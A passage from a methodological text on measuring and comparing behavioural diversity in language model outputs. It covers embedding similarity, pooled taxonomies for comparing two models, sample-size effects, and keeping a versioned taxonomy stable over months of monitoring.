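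Another difficulty is that raw cosine similarities between unrelated texts are rarely 0, which lowers the effective number. If every pair of the original five clusters had a similarity of 0.3, the effective number at order 2 would fall from 2.41 to 1.69. At 0.85, which is typical of unrelated pairs in some embedding models, it would be 1.10, even if the five behaviours were unrelated. Reports should therefore name the embedding model and state how the analyst converted its scores into similarities, because effective numbers from different embedding models aren't comparable without this information.

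### Comparing two models

Clustering each model's outputs separately can give different counts for models whose outputs are nearly identical. Suppose Model A's outputs lie at 0, 1, 3, 4, 10, 11, 13 and 14 on a line, and Model B's lie at 0, 1, 3.1, 4.1, 10, 11, 13.1 and 14.1. Each output of Model B is within 0.1 of the corresponding output of Model A. If the analyst joins neighbours up to 2 apart, Model A has two clusters, but Model B has four, because two of its gaps are 2.1. The analyst could then wrongly report that Model B has twice as many behaviours. If the analyst pools all 16 outputs first, the same threshold gives two clusters, and both models appear in both. Other thresholds can change the number of clusters in the pool, but in this example both models always appear in the same number of them.

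Using k-means with the same k for each model has the opposite fault, since the counts are equal even if one model is far more varied. A fair comparison uses one set of categories for both models:

1. Run both models on the same tasks, with the same instructions, output format and number of replies per task.
2. Draw the same number of outputs from each, so that neither has more influence on the clusters, and pool them.
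3. Build one taxonomy from the pool without showing the namers and reviewers which model produced each output.
4. Assign all the outputs to it by the same rule, including a "none" option.
5. Count the categories in which each model appears, at equal sample sizes and preferably also at equal coverage.
6. Resample whole tasks to see how much the difference varies by chance.
7. Repeat the comparison at several resolutions.

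If Model B appears in more categories than Model A at 20, 40 and 80 clusters, the claim that it is more varied doesn't depend on a single choice of cluster count. If the order changes, the report should say which model is more varied at each level of detail.

*The One-Word Census* (2026) uses a shared standard in a simple case. It gave 105 models the same 96 prompts, nearly all of the form "Name a[n] X. Reply with one word only", and collected up to eight answers from each model per prompt. It scores each answer by how rare it is among the pooled answers of all the other models, so it can measure unusualness without building a separate list of categories for each model.

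The study also reports the number of distinct answers divided by the number of replies. This ratio depends on the number of replies. A model that is equally likely to choose any of four words will give about 2.7 different words on average in four replies and 3.6 in eight, so the ratio falls from 0.68 to 0.45 although the model hasn't changed. Comparing a ratio from four replies with one from eight would therefore be a mistake.

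*Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) uses 31 of the same prompts and finds that answers become less varied when models have to reply in JSON, a structured format for software. It compares models with each other only within the same format. If an analyst tested one model in JSON and another in ordinary text, the format could account for the whole difference between them.

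Pooling longer outputs also has a weakness, because models differ in wording and an embedding may separate one model's polite refusals from another's blunt ones. If a cluster contains outputs from only one model, someone should read it alongside its nearest neighbours before concluding that the other model lacks that behaviour. Step 3 reduces the risk of error, because reviewers who don't know which model produced an output are less likely to mistake a difference in style for a difference in behaviour.

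One model can also be more varied than another by one measure and less varied by a different one. Suppose Model A has the five shares above, and Model B divides its outputs equally among four categories. Model A has more categories, but Model B has the higher effective number at order 2 (4 against 2.41). Chiu and Chao note that in such cases any ranking holds only for a particular order. For most decisions, the shares themselves are more useful than either the category count or the effective number. A team choosing between two agents will learn more from knowing that one asks before deleting files in 90% of cases and the other in 40% than from knowing that each agent's outputs fall into 35 categories.

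### Keeping a taxonomy over time

A team that monitors a model every month needs a fixed taxonomy, or it can't tell whether the model or the categories have changed. But a fixed taxonomy can hide new behaviour, a risk Dar describes as imposing a "stale lens" on new data. With simple k-means clustering, Dar's tool puts new behaviour into the nearest existing cluster, so a new kind of failure looks like growth in an old one.

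If categories have written definitions and a "none" option, the team can notice new behaviour earlier, because it can raise the share of unassigned outputs. The team can then cluster those outputs, read them, and decide whether to add a category. Behaviour may also have changed if a cluster's new members lie further from its centroid than the old ones did.

Dar's tool never alters a published taxonomy. Any edit creates a new version. The tool versions the data separately, so a team can sort new runs with an old taxonomy or old runs with a new one. Before publishing, the coding agent that builds the taxonomy has to state what it left broad or dropped.

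Sorting the outputs from both periods with both versions of the taxonomy shows how much of a change comes from the new categories. In this invented example, a team built its first taxonomy in March and a second in September, using outputs from both months.

| Outputs | March taxonomy | September taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| March | 35 categories present, 4% unassigned | 39 categories present, 3% unassigned |
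| September | 33 categories present, 11% unassigned | 41 categories present, 4% unassigned |

Counting each month's outputs with that month's taxonomy gives a rise from 35 to 41 behaviours. Applying the September taxonomy to both months gives a rise of only two, from 39 to 41, so the other four categories come from the revision. Applying the March taxonomy to both gives a fall from 35 to 33, but the share of outputs left unassigned nearly tripled, so the team shouldn't conclude that the model became less varied. Both rows need equal sample sizes.

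The version of the software that assigns outputs to categories should also stay fixed. Centroids from one embedding model are meaningless in another, and a newer language model may apply the same written definition more broadly. Before changing either model, the team should sort an old batch with both versions of the software and count how many outputs change category. If 8% do, a later change of 5 percentage points in one category may come from the new software rather than the monitored model.
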